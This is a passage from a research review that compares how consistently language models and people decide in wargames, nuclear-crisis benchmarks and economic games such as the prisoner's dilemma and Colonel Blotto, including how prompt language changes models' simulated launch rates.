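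The data for a better test may already exist. The researchers state that they have published everything except private information about the players, and comparing spread requires only each team's choices. An analyst would calculate pairwise disagreement on each action within each version of the game, separately for people and models, and then average the results. The front page of the study's public repository, Anthony Corso's *LLMWargaming*, describes the 107-player experiment, so the later teams may be missing. With six human teams per version, even the full data would give imprecise figures for any one action, but an average over 21 actions and eight versions could be informative.

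### Students and six newer models

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with groups of MBA students in four simulations. These covered the Middle East, the Arctic, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation. In each round, the group made one economic, one security and one political choice, each with three to six options.

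The researchers gave the same material to six models and counted how often each model picked exactly the option the students had picked.

| Model | Agreement with students, round 1 | Agreement with students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

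Picking at random among three to six options would give 17% to 33% agreement. Most models did better than that in the first round, but none clearly did in the second. The top four models in the first round are too close to rank because the figures are based on only 63 choices.

Exact agreement is a strict measure. When choosing an economic step for the United States against China, the students sanctioned Communist Party members, Gemini cut semiconductor exports by 10%, and Grok cut them by 50%. Both models' choices count as complete misses, although Gemini's was closer to the students' on the researchers' severity scale.

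A bigger problem is that only one group of students made each choice, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. Gemini's 54% would be poor if two groups typically agreed 90% of the time, but if they agreed only half the time, Gemini would agree with the students about as often as another group of students would. Agreement that low is plausible. In the milder crisis of the International Crisis Wargame, two cabinets agreed about nuclear alert only 56% of the time, even though they had just two options.

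A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because its answers vary less. Suppose 50% of student groups would choose one option, 30% a second and 20% a third. Two randomly chosen groups would agree 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). A model that always chose the most popular option would agree with a randomly chosen group 50% of the time.

The models agreed with one another a little more than with the students. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 with the students included. Adding one human choice to six model choices affects only 6 of the 21 possible pairs, so alpha between students and models would have to be roughly 0.34 to lower the total by 0.02. This gap is modest, and without a figure for agreement between student groups, we can't tell whether the models are more alike than people are. Solopova and colleagues suggest that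 the models share assumptions from similar training.

### Why did agreement fall in the second round?

Solopova and colleagues think the models and the students agreed less as the scenarios became more complex, but two features of the design could produce the same drop in agreement.

The students learned and discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices. The models were prompted to answer both rounds in a single response, so they chose their second moves without learning those results. Each model also chose for every country, while each student group chose for one and had to guess what the others would do.

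The wildfire simulation also had only one round. Models and students agreed most in that simulation, so leaving it out lowers the second-round average even if nothing else changes. Gemini matched the students on 34 of 63 choices in the first round and 15 of 45 in the second. In the most extreme case, where it matched them on all 18 wildfire choices, it would have matched on only 16 of the other 45 in the first round, almost the same as in the second. The fall from 54% to 33% may therefore overstate how much the two sides diverged.

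The study also measured the severity of the chosen actions on a six-level scale. Severity rose from the first round to the second for every model. The students also escalated moderately, and the spread of their choices hardly changed. Qwen and Grok varied more across scenarios, while Mistral's severity rose sharply but its answers stayed more concentrated. The paper describes Gemini inconsistently, with its rise listed among the strongest in the results section but described as gradual and human-like in the discussion.

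These widths combine choices made for different countries in different crises, so they don't measure variation between people. Australia and China, for example, would likely act with different severity. The researchers described the widths from charts and used statistical tests only to compare levels of severity. Each model answered each question once, so the study can't measure how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated, and some of the apparent differences between models may be due to chance.

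Using students is probably a smaller weakness than it seems. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that expertise matters more in technical or tactical games than in games of broad strategy, where many undergraduates play much like experienced officials. Still, Solopova and colleagues overstate their finding when they say the models partly diverge from "expert judgment".

### One committee against one model

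In an earlier game, the model was the opposite of aggressive. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, which George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in December 2023 using a crisis adapted from a Hoover scenario about the Taiwan Strait. Nine people played the deputies on the US National Security Council, and GPT-4 played the same nine roles in a separate committee. Staff members played China and responded separately to what each committee did.

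The people were consistently more forceful than GPT-4. When Chinese ships surrounded a disabled American destroyer, the people allowed lethal force to reach the destroyer if other means failed, while GPT-4 allowed only defensive force and recommended high-level diplomacy. When China threatened trade routes, the people prepared naval escorts for merchant ships, drawing on their memory of the 1980s "tanker war" with Iran, and ordered a cyberattack on Chinese jamming equipment. GPT-4 strengthened cyber defences and recommended limited sanctions. China backed down in the game against the people but seized two island groups from Taiwan in the game against GPT-4.

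The game cannot establish that people are more hawkish than models or that their firmness worked. It had only one human committee and one run of the model. Two cabinets in the International Crisis Wargame typically disagreed on one or two of six major military steps after reading the same briefing, so two human committees might well have differed in much the same way. The China team was American and had contact with the human committee during the game. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these limits, and add that GPT-4 left some questions unanswered and nobody asked them again.

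In this game, the people changed their goals as the crisis developed, while GPT-4 largely kept the priorities it had set at the start. The same institute saw something similar in November 2025, when 15 NATO defence attachés faced a Russia played by ChatGPT in a crisis near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the attachés and outside specialists on Russia found the model's moves coherent and often realistic, but too logical and too measured. The model kept up steady pressure whatever NATO did. It never threatened nuclear use and never made the sudden, disproportionate moves that the specialists expected from the Kremlin.

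This is partly because the prompt penalised escalation and didn't describe Vladimir Putin's personality. The people and the model also played different sides, so their choices can't be compared directly.

This steadiness within a game is compatible with the benchmark results, in which models often changed their answer to the same prompt. During a game, a model's input includes its earlier moves, and it tends to continue them. A new run starts without those moves and may develop differently. The attachés saw one game, so they could judge how predictable the model was from turn to turn but not how different a second game would have been.

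### Imitating a team and advising one

In most of these experiments, the model stood in for people. Lamparth and colleagues told it to behave as humans would, and Wolfe had a model behave as Russia would. An adviser instead recommends what the president should do. A model could predict accurately that a human team would open fire and still advise against it. The match counts therefore measure imitation and may poorly predict the advice the same model would give.

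*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that more closely resembled getting real advice. The CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel gave six players their own GPT-4o assistants. The players chose from six personas, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive.

Here the personas did make a difference. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it gave a detailed list of aggressive ones. When asked about Ukraine, the Tactician focused on the short term without being told to. Personas had worked less well in an earlier trial with the much smaller Mistral 7B, where assistants built from the players' own preferences were surprisingly similar.

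This is consistent with the results for the pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan game. Here GPT-4o played one character instead of six, and the description told it directly what kind of action to favour. Brennan and colleagues also read the assistants' replies rather than counting decisions, and an assistant can sound aggressive without changing what anyone does. Three-quarters of the players who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, but no group played without assistants, so the game can't show whether those suggestions changed the final decisions.

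As late as September 2026, League and Dawson still listed comparisons between AI and human play among the work the field needed to do.

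## Is a model less steady than a person asked twice?

The closest human evidence to asking a model the same question twice comes from professionals who rejudged old cases without knowing it, and from people who chose repeatedly between the same gambles. Nobody has had a head of government decide the same crisis twice with no memory of the first decision. Some of Kennedy's advisers changed their minds in October 1962, but by then they had argued for days and seen new photographs.

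### Professionals who judged the same case twice

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a print from a known person. They can declare a match, rule one out, or call the comparison inconclusive. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each, without telling them that they had judged the same pairs about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated their decision about 90% of the time when the prints came from the same finger and 86% when they came from different fingers.

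Most changes were to or from "inconclusive", and they were concentrated on particular prints. On 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs, the examiners all initially agreed about whether to declare a match, and at least one examiner later changed that decision on only two of those pairs. At least one examiner changed that decision on 44 of the other 132 pairs.

When examiners rated a comparison as difficult, they repeated 69% of their own matches and 70% of their own exclusions. Two different examiners agreed on 55% of difficult matches and 50% of difficult exclusions. Much of what looks like a difference of opinion between experts would therefore also appear if we asked one expert twice.

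Pathologists were more consistent over a shorter interval. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes an exercise in which they scored the same 15 lung cancer samples on two days, judging whether a protein that guides treatment exceeded each of two cutoffs. Their two scores fell on the same side of the cutoff 95.9% of the time for one cutoff and 91.4% for the other. The pathologists were being trained in this task, and some may have remembered their first scores.

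Questions about fingerprints and tissue samples have correct answers, and examiners learn shared methods for finding them. A decision about whether to fire on a ship has neither a correct answer nor a shared method, so if any of these figures applies to a crisis, it is probably the one for difficult comparisons.

### Repeated gambles

Choices between gambles are more like crisis decisions in that they depend on how much risk a person will accept. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, analysed an experiment in which 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice, about two weeks apart. One of the lotteries they chose was then played for money. On average, people reversed 29% of their choices.

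The group's preferred lottery changed in only 4 of the 91 pairs. Someone who saw only the totals would have thought that people's preferences were stable, even though nearly a third of individual choices changed.

Kovalenko and colleagues tried to predict the reversals from the first round alone. If everyone has the same probability p of choosing the first lottery in a pair, and nobody remembers their earlier choice, a person switches with probability 2p(1 − p), the usual formula for pairwise disagreement.

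The formula predicted the general pattern well but overestimated the number of switches, especially for pairs on which people were evenly divided, as we would expect if people also have lasting differences in taste. If those differences explained all the disagreement, no one would switch, as with the hypothetical staff whose analysts never changed their answers. The people in this experiment fell between that extreme and a group of identical, forgetful choosers, apparently nearer to the second.

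Other experiments find similar rates for hard choices. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated 70.8% of choices between options they valued almost equally, and in *Ambiguity preferences for health* the figure was 76%. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in this literature. But they come from ordinary people choosing between small prizes. A president with lives at stake might think harder and reverse less often, though he might also be more tired.

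### A leader whose memory is erased

Suppose a president reads a briefing and orders a blockade. Overnight, someone erases her memory of both, and in the morning her staff hand her the same briefing. Would she order a blockade again?

A president who remembered choosing a blockade would very probably choose it again. She could recall her reasons and repeat them, and she may have announced the decision, so changing it would hurt her standing with allies and voters. This consistency is real, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the briefing leads her to a blockade. A new run of a model has no earlier answer to recall or defend, so comparing it with a president who remembers would make the model look less steady than it is.

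The fair comparison is with a president who gets the same crisis briefing on two mornings and, before the second, forgets everything since she first opened it. If she forgot her order but remembered her arguments, she would start the second morning with most of her reasoning already done. She keeps her temperament and experience, which correspond roughly to what a model has learned in training.

The closest researchers can come to this is a blind retest, in which people don't notice that the questions are repeated. This seems to work for dull material. In *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans*, people chose between the same 200 pairs of lotteries in three weekly sessions, and none reported noticing the repetition. It would not work for a president deciding on a blockade, which is one reason no such test exists.

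Even if the president's memory of her first answer were perfectly erased, she would have slept and her mood might have changed, whereas nothing happens to a model between two runs. Human retests may therefore exaggerate how random a person's judgment is at any given moment, though the fingerprint data suggest that long intervals don't add much. When examiners decided whether a print was clear enough to identify someone, they repeated 92.2% of their decisions after a few days and 89.7% after seven months. The effects of mood and sleep should still count if the question is whether advice would have differed on another day.

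The benchmark changes when a model keeps its earlier answer. In a continuing conversation, the fair comparison is with a person who remembers.

### How the rates compare

The blind retests can be compared with the escalation prompts of the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, where all five runs agreed on 43% of prompts and exactly four agreed on another 24%. If the remaining prompts split three to two, the most agreement possible, two runs on the same prompt would choose different options 29% of the time.

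| Who answered twice | Interval | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists, above or below a cutoff | One day | 4–9% |
| Fingerprint examiners, typical test pairs | Seven months | 10–14% |
| Fingerprint examiners, difficult pairs | Seven months | About 30% |
| People choosing between two lotteries | Two weeks | 29% |
| Eight models, nuclear option or not | New run | 10–14% |
| Eight models, exact choice among five options | New run | At least 29% |

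The models' rates fall within the human range, but dividing one row by another would be misleading because the rates depend on how answers are categorized. The two model rows describe the same answers, and the rate more than doubles when we count every change of option instead of only changes between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Similarly, fingerprint examiners' consistency fell from 89.7% to 84.6% when Ulery and colleagues distinguished three grades of print quality instead of two. The rates also depend on the mix of cases, since any person or model would look steady on a test made up of obvious fingerprints or obvious crises.

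These figures don't show whether models in general are more or less steady than a person asked twice. The answer probably depends on the model, because the gap between the most consistent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.2, is large.

Results from gambling experiments are similarly mixed. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), each model repeated the tasks 30 times under each condition, and the answers clustered tightly for most models and conditions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared several models with people on a betting task. Two of the models chose more predictably than the people or the other models did.

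*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared models with people, but its results can't show which are steadier because it measured repeat variation in the models and between-person variation in the people. It asked 20 models and an online sample of 360 Americans to choose between the same pairs of gambles, then calculated how large a majority the more popular gamble received, on average. All the leading models scored higher than the people. But each model's score came from asking it the same question ten times, while the human score came from pooling the whole sample.

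### Changes that should make no difference

An adviser's answer can also change with the wording of the question. The best-known human example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described it as certain to let 400 die, only 22% preferred it.

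Political experience doesn't seem to protect against this. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The framing of a problem strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks, and across all the tasks they were at least as prone to such errors as people outside politics. The tasks didn't involve a military crisis. Framing experiments also usually show each version to different people, so they measure how much wording changes a group's answers, not how often one politician would contradict himself.

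Ge and colleagues found that the effect of framing on a model depended on how its developers had trained it. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made almost the same choices regardless of which gamble came first or whether the researchers presented outcomes as gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to both order and framing, more so than the human sample, which was closer to the reasoning models.

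A model that resists one irrelevant feature may not resist another. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and the model advises Alpha in the last round, after nine prewritten rounds of escalation. A nuclear launch destroys Beta and wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent tells the model that its leaders expect to win, and never mentions civilians or ethics.

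Each model answered 30 times for each language and scenario. The table shows how often four of them launched.

| Model and scenario | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sides level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Alpha losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alpha winning | 53% | 13% |
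| GPT-5.2, Alpha winning | 100% | 97% |

When the sides were level, Sonnet was fairly steady within each language but still unreliable, because its answer depended on the language used. Two runs in English would disagree 13% of the time and two runs in Japanese 28% of the time, but one run in each language would disagree 78% of the time. A team that tested the model only in English would find it fairly consistent and would not learn that colleagues using it in Japanese were usually getting the opposite advice.

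In the scenario where Alpha is winning, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in, to test whether that mattered more than the language of the prompt. The language of the reasoning had by far the larger effect. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%.

Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs when it had no instruction about reasoning, and in 93% when it was told to write its analysis in English, the language it was already using. The instruction added no facts about the crisis, but it changed the launch rate by more than switching to Japanese did in the original version of this scenario.

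Five of the nine models showed no language effect. Four of them launched in nearly every run, so they showed little restraint that Japanese could strengthen. But the fifth, Gemini 3 Flash, launched in 79% of English runs and 85% of Japanese runs when Alpha was winning.

Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more closely than English texts do. The reasoning that Sonnet and Opus wrote in Japanese often mentioned moral duty or civilian deaths. But French also cut Sonnet's launches from 40% to 0% when Alpha was winning, so a specifically Japanese association can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which could have introduced small differences in tone. Those differences can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the crisis description was in English both times.

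People also decide differently in another language. In *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), Boaz Keysar, Sayuri Hayakawa and Sun Gyu An found that the framing effect in problems like the disease one disappeared when people read them in a foreign language. Albert Costa and colleagues, in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. About 20% said yes in their native language and 33% in a foreign one.

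These results are a poor match for Sonnet's. The usual explanation is that a foreign language feels less emotional, so the effect depends on which language is foreign to the reader. If anything, reading in a foreign language also made people more willing to kill, while Japanese made Sonnet less willing. A proper comparison would randomly assign bilingual officers to read Touchent's scenario in Japanese or English, and we don't know how much the language would change their answers.

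### A group game in which models kept changing their answers

One experiment did find that models change their answers far more than people do. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) used a game in which each player submits a number and the group has 15 rounds to make the total equal a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much.

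The human data came from an experiment published in 2011, which had 18 sessions of ten games each, with 2 to 17 players. Maini and colleagues repeated the sessions with the same group sizes and targets, using copies of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, all of which are now old. They measured switching as the share of players who changed their number from one round to the next.

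Model groups often started with nearly every player switching, and at the end of a game they were still switching much more than people. People switched less as the total approached the target, especially in medium and large groups. When people knew the size of the error, 4% of players in groups of two or three and 19% in groups of ten or more kept the same number for an entire game. No player in any of the model groups did so.

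Keeping still helps because everyone receives the same feedback. If three players' total is 20 short of the target and each adds 20, the new total is 40 too high. If two of them had kept still, the third could have corrected the whole error alone. The model groups tended to overshoot in this way. When they knew the size of the error, they corrected by about 1.4 times the required amount on average, while human groups corrected by about 0.8 times.

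Changing a guess in this game is different from changing an answer to a repeated briefing. The players received new information after every round, so changing a number was often reasonable. The models could also see their earlier guesses, whereas a model given a crisis prompt in a new run can't see its earlier answers. We therefore can't use the ratio of model switching to human switching in this game to estimate how much more often a model would reverse its advice on a blockade than a person would.

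The game shows that a model can be unsteady even when it has access to its own earlier answers. By contrast, ChatGPT kept up much the same pressure throughout the Svalbard game, where its earlier moves were also part of its input. The two games used different models, prompts and feedback, so it is hard to say why ChatGPT was steadier.

Switching didn't always hurt the group either. In groups of two or three that learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 6.7 rounds on average and people needed 9.3. Maini and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number, and could raise the chance that it did so from almost zero to almost 100%. The versions between those extremes often solved the most games.

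## Do repeated model runs cover the range of human choices, and for the same reasons?

Suppose ten cabinets and ten runs of one model respond to the same incident at sea, and we score each response from 0 (a diplomatic protest) to 10 (an air strike). Five cabinets protest and five order air strikes. Five runs recommend a naval patrol, which scores 4, and five recommend a blockade, which scores 6. Both groups average 5, but every cabinet is 5 points from that average and every run is only 1 point from it. Groups with the same average can therefore have very different spreads.

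Equal spreads can also mislead. In each group, 25 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so pairwise disagreement is 0.56 in both. Yet no run recommended anything that a cabinet chose, so an official who used the runs to anticipate a cabinet's decision would miss both the restraint and the attack. Real models can leave similar gaps. For example, none of Payne's models ever made a concession.

To find out whether repeated model runs cover the range of human choices, we have to compare the averages, the spread and the options chosen. Researchers have come closest to doing this with simple games that they can give to hundreds of people and many models.

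### The same cooperation rate from different players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave the game to six models and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. In some versions, players knew how many rounds they would play, while in others a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. The table shows how often the models and people cooperated.

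| Version of the game | People | Six models together | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10% | 16% | 38% | 0% |
| 0% chance of another round | 9% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27% | 38% | 100% | 2% |
| 75% chance of another round | 38% | 38% | 99% | 1% |

In the last version, people and models cooperated equally often, and two choices drawn at random from either group would disagree 47% of the time. But the disagreement among the models' choices comes mostly from differences between models. Two choices from the same model would disagree only about 21% of the time, averaged across the six models. Even that probably overstates how much each model varies when a run is repeated, because it combines rounds with different histories. An office that used only DeepSeek-R1 would almost never see a recommendation to cooperate.

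Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found an even wider range among 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games where players benefit from matching each other's choices, and coordination rates there were between 62% and 85%.

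People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round games. This is near the middle of the models' range, but the models played ten rounds, and an average doesn't show how widely people vary. In the last of ten rounds, when nobody can retaliate, people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round and Gemini 3 Pro never did, so the human rate falls between theirs, but neither model is a good guide to it.

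### Are the models' answers less varied?

Zheng and colleagues also had their six models play rock-paper-scissors against one another and against copies of themselves. They checked whether each player's next move depended on having just won, lost or tied. It did for 36 of 90 people (40%) and 63 of 126 model runs (50%). Chance could explain this difference, especially since all 126 runs came from only six models.

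Models and people differed more clearly in how they reacted to a result. After losing with rock, many models switched to scissors, the move that rock beats, and some models made this kind of switch more than 60% of the time. People's habits varied more. Some repeated a winning move and changed a losing one, while others did the opposite.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, five models also gave less diverse answers than 360 people across three standard psychological tasks. In one task, players repeatedly drew from four decks of cards with hidden rewards and penalties. Two of the decks were equally good in the long run, and by the last ten rounds people drew from them about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the other. A pool of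 the five models would cover both choices, but each model leaned towards one.

The researchers tried to change GPT-4o's behaviour by varying the temperature, the story around the task, and the age, gender, ethnicity and attitude to risk of the character it played. Its overall pattern of choices stayed much the same, which fits the weak effect of personas in the Taiwan Strait game. However, they ran each variation only ten times and on one model. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception to the general finding, since it was about as variable as people in a card-sorting task. The human participants were mostly students at two universities in Xi'an, China, with an average age of 19, so a broader sample would probably have been more diverse.

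### A result in the other direction

The Colonel Blotto game comes closer to a military decision because each side divides limited forces among several battlefields. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) used a version about an election. Each player divides up to 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever makes more trips to a state wins it. No single plan beats all others, so a player has to guess what opponents will do.

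In the largest tournament, 207 plans from people faced 207 plans from 26 models. Each plan divided 100 trips among nine states. People took all of the top ten places. The models relied heavily on a few numbers. Of their allocations to individual states, 85% ended in 0, 1 or 2, and 43% ended in 1, compared with 19% for people. Eleven was an obvious choice because an even split gives each state about 11 trips.

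Dagaev and colleagues also counted how many states in each plan received more than 11 trips, as a rough measure of how far a player moved from an even split. On this measure the models look more varied. The published categories cover one to eight such states, which leaves out 2% of people's plans and 28% of the models'. Those plans must have had no state above 11 trips, because nine such states would need at least 108 trips, more than a plan allows.

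| States with more than 11 trips | People's plans | Models' plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28% |
| One | 7% | 27% |
| Two to four | 27% | 13% |
| Five | 48% | 19% |
| Six to eight | 16% | 14% |

Whether people or models vary more depends on how we categorize their plans. If we compare the exact number of states, two plans from people differ 72% of the time and two from models differ 80% of the time. But a plan that gives every state 11 trips is almost the same as one that gives a single state 12. If we treat "none" and "one" as the same choice, the figures become 71% for people and 65% for models.

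Each model contributed about eight plans, so the models' spread also combines variation between runs of the same model with differences between models. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged more than four times as many points as the weakest. We can't tell from the pooled figures how much of the human range a single model would cover in 207 runs.

### Can a higher temperature fill the gap?

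In another game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33. A player who expects them to reason that way should pick 22, and repeating the argument forever leads to 0. Economists call these steps levels of reasoning. People's first guesses average about 37, because some take no steps, some take one or two, and a few take more.

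Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 on this number game and on a game about contributing to a common fund. In the number game, each size's guesses clustered on one or two numbers. The largest guessed 44.44 (two-thirds of two-thirds of 100) with almost no variation at any temperature from 0.2 to 1.3.

Where temperature had an effect, it widened the scatter around one level of reasoning rather than producing a mixture of levels. Pooling different model sizes, settings and prompts came closer to human variability. On Teo's measure of relative dispersion, a single setup scored 0.109, the pool 0.179 and people 0.200, so pooling closed about three-quarters of the gap. Some of that extra variety may come from small models that play badly. The smallest has half a billion parameters, and smaller models contributed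 more to the common fund when the prompt told them to compete. Such a pool could vary almost as much as people do and still represent human reasoning poorly.

### Why it is hard to say how big the gap is

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies of models in strategic games. The studies mostly agreed that models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the solution that game theory recommends. One of the fifteen directly examined how much behavior varied, and it found models less varied than people in a simulated market.

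Teo usually could not extract the size of the difference. The studies measured different outcomes, often left sample sizes out of their abstracts, and mostly took their human figures from older experiments instead of testing people and models side by side. Two of the fifteen studies had no human comparison. Teo worked largely from abstracts, so the full papers may contain more usable figures.

Even the agreement about direction rules out very little, because game theory recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. A model could therefore cooperate either more or less than people do and still fit the general description.

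We can be fairly confident that a single model usually covers less of the range of human choices than a pool of models does. These studies don't support a general figure such as "models are half as varied as people", and none of them involved a military crisis.

### Where the differences come from

People who disagree about a crisis often differ in their beliefs, as Kennedy and LeMay did about Khrushchev, or in their experience, role or information. Runs of one model with the same prompt and settings differ only because tokens are drawn at random. Rewording the prompt or using another developer's model adds further differences.

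Training can produce large differences in how often models cooperate. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. All four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%, so predictions based on the developer alone would often be poor. From older to newer models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash.

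Teo's review argues that people and models reach their choices by different routes. He treats a human choice as the textbook solution plus a correction that comes from limited time, memory and calculation. He suggests that a model can retrieve the textbook solution to a famous game from its training data and skip the correction. This fits DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but Claude 3.5 always cooperated when there was no chance of another round, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated in the last round. These are serious counterexamples because the prisoner's dilemma is probably the most famous game of all.

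Teo's experiment with the common fund gives better evidence that models and people choose for different reasons. Each of four players received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. In the human data, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, usually explained as people lowering their expectations of one another. Among the models, contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. A model could therefore match people's choices in the first round and still not react to the other players as people do. The experiment used Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may react differently.

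### Is this a difference in kind?

Human disagreement may reflect something about the people, while disagreement between runs may come only from random sampling. We can test this by checking whether stable traits predict the variation, whether reasons given beforehand explain it, and whether it changes when the relevant facts change.

Personal traits predict some of the differences between people, but the obvious traits are often poor predictors. In the first Blotto tournament, people with scientific or technical backgrounds did slightly better, while gender, education and employment made no clear difference. In the Carnegie workshops, professional background did not predict differences between participants.

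A person's other opinions help predict their answer to a survey question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, surveyed 1,052 American adults on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Guessing the most common answer for every question was right 59% of the time. A statistical model given a person's demographics and other survey answers was right 73% of the time.

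Identical runs of a model share all their traits, so traits cannot predict which run will recommend an attack, only how often the model will recommend one. In this respect, differences between runs are unlike lasting differences between people. Differences between models are a closer match, because a model's training affects its answers in every run.

Reasons given beforehand are harder to assess. McNamara's support for a blockade fitted a rule he had stated on the first day of the missile crisis, which helps explain his choice. But people can be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the right, then said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered.

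A model can also write down its reasons before it chooses. Affonso found that Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through the ninth round of a ten-round game, then about strategy and defection in the tenth, when they stopped cooperating. Written reasoning can also affect the choice, since telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese sharply reduced its nuclear launches in Touchent's scenario. But random sampling produces the reasons as well as the choice. If one run produces an argument for restraint and another produces one for force, the arguments may explain the two recommendations but not why the arguments themselves differed. McNamara's rule lasted for days, whereas a new run starts without the reasons an earlier run gave.

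The evidence on relevant facts is more mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, people responded to a relevant change by cooperating more when the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, while the six models' average hardly changed. The models did respond to a change that was only in the wording. A game with one round is the same as a game with a 0% chance of another round, and people treated the two almost identically. On average, the models cooperated twice as often in the second version, apparently because it mentioned the possibility of another round.

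The same models also did poorly against a rock-paper-scissors program that usually repeated its move after losing. Over 50 rounds, people finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead of the program, while the models finished an average of 6.4 wins behind it.

Newer models did much better in a larger study. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models in 300-round games against 15 programs, most of which followed patterns that a player could learn. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 found the patterns sooner than people and won more often, though people eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

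Wang and colleagues then searched for short computer programs that could predict each player's next move. The best simple program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The best programs for Gemini tracked which moves tended to follow which, and the best one for GPT-5.1 used a longer history. These programs describe behaviour and may not match what happens inside a person or a model. Still, the study is good evidence against the claim that models generally respond less to facts than people do.

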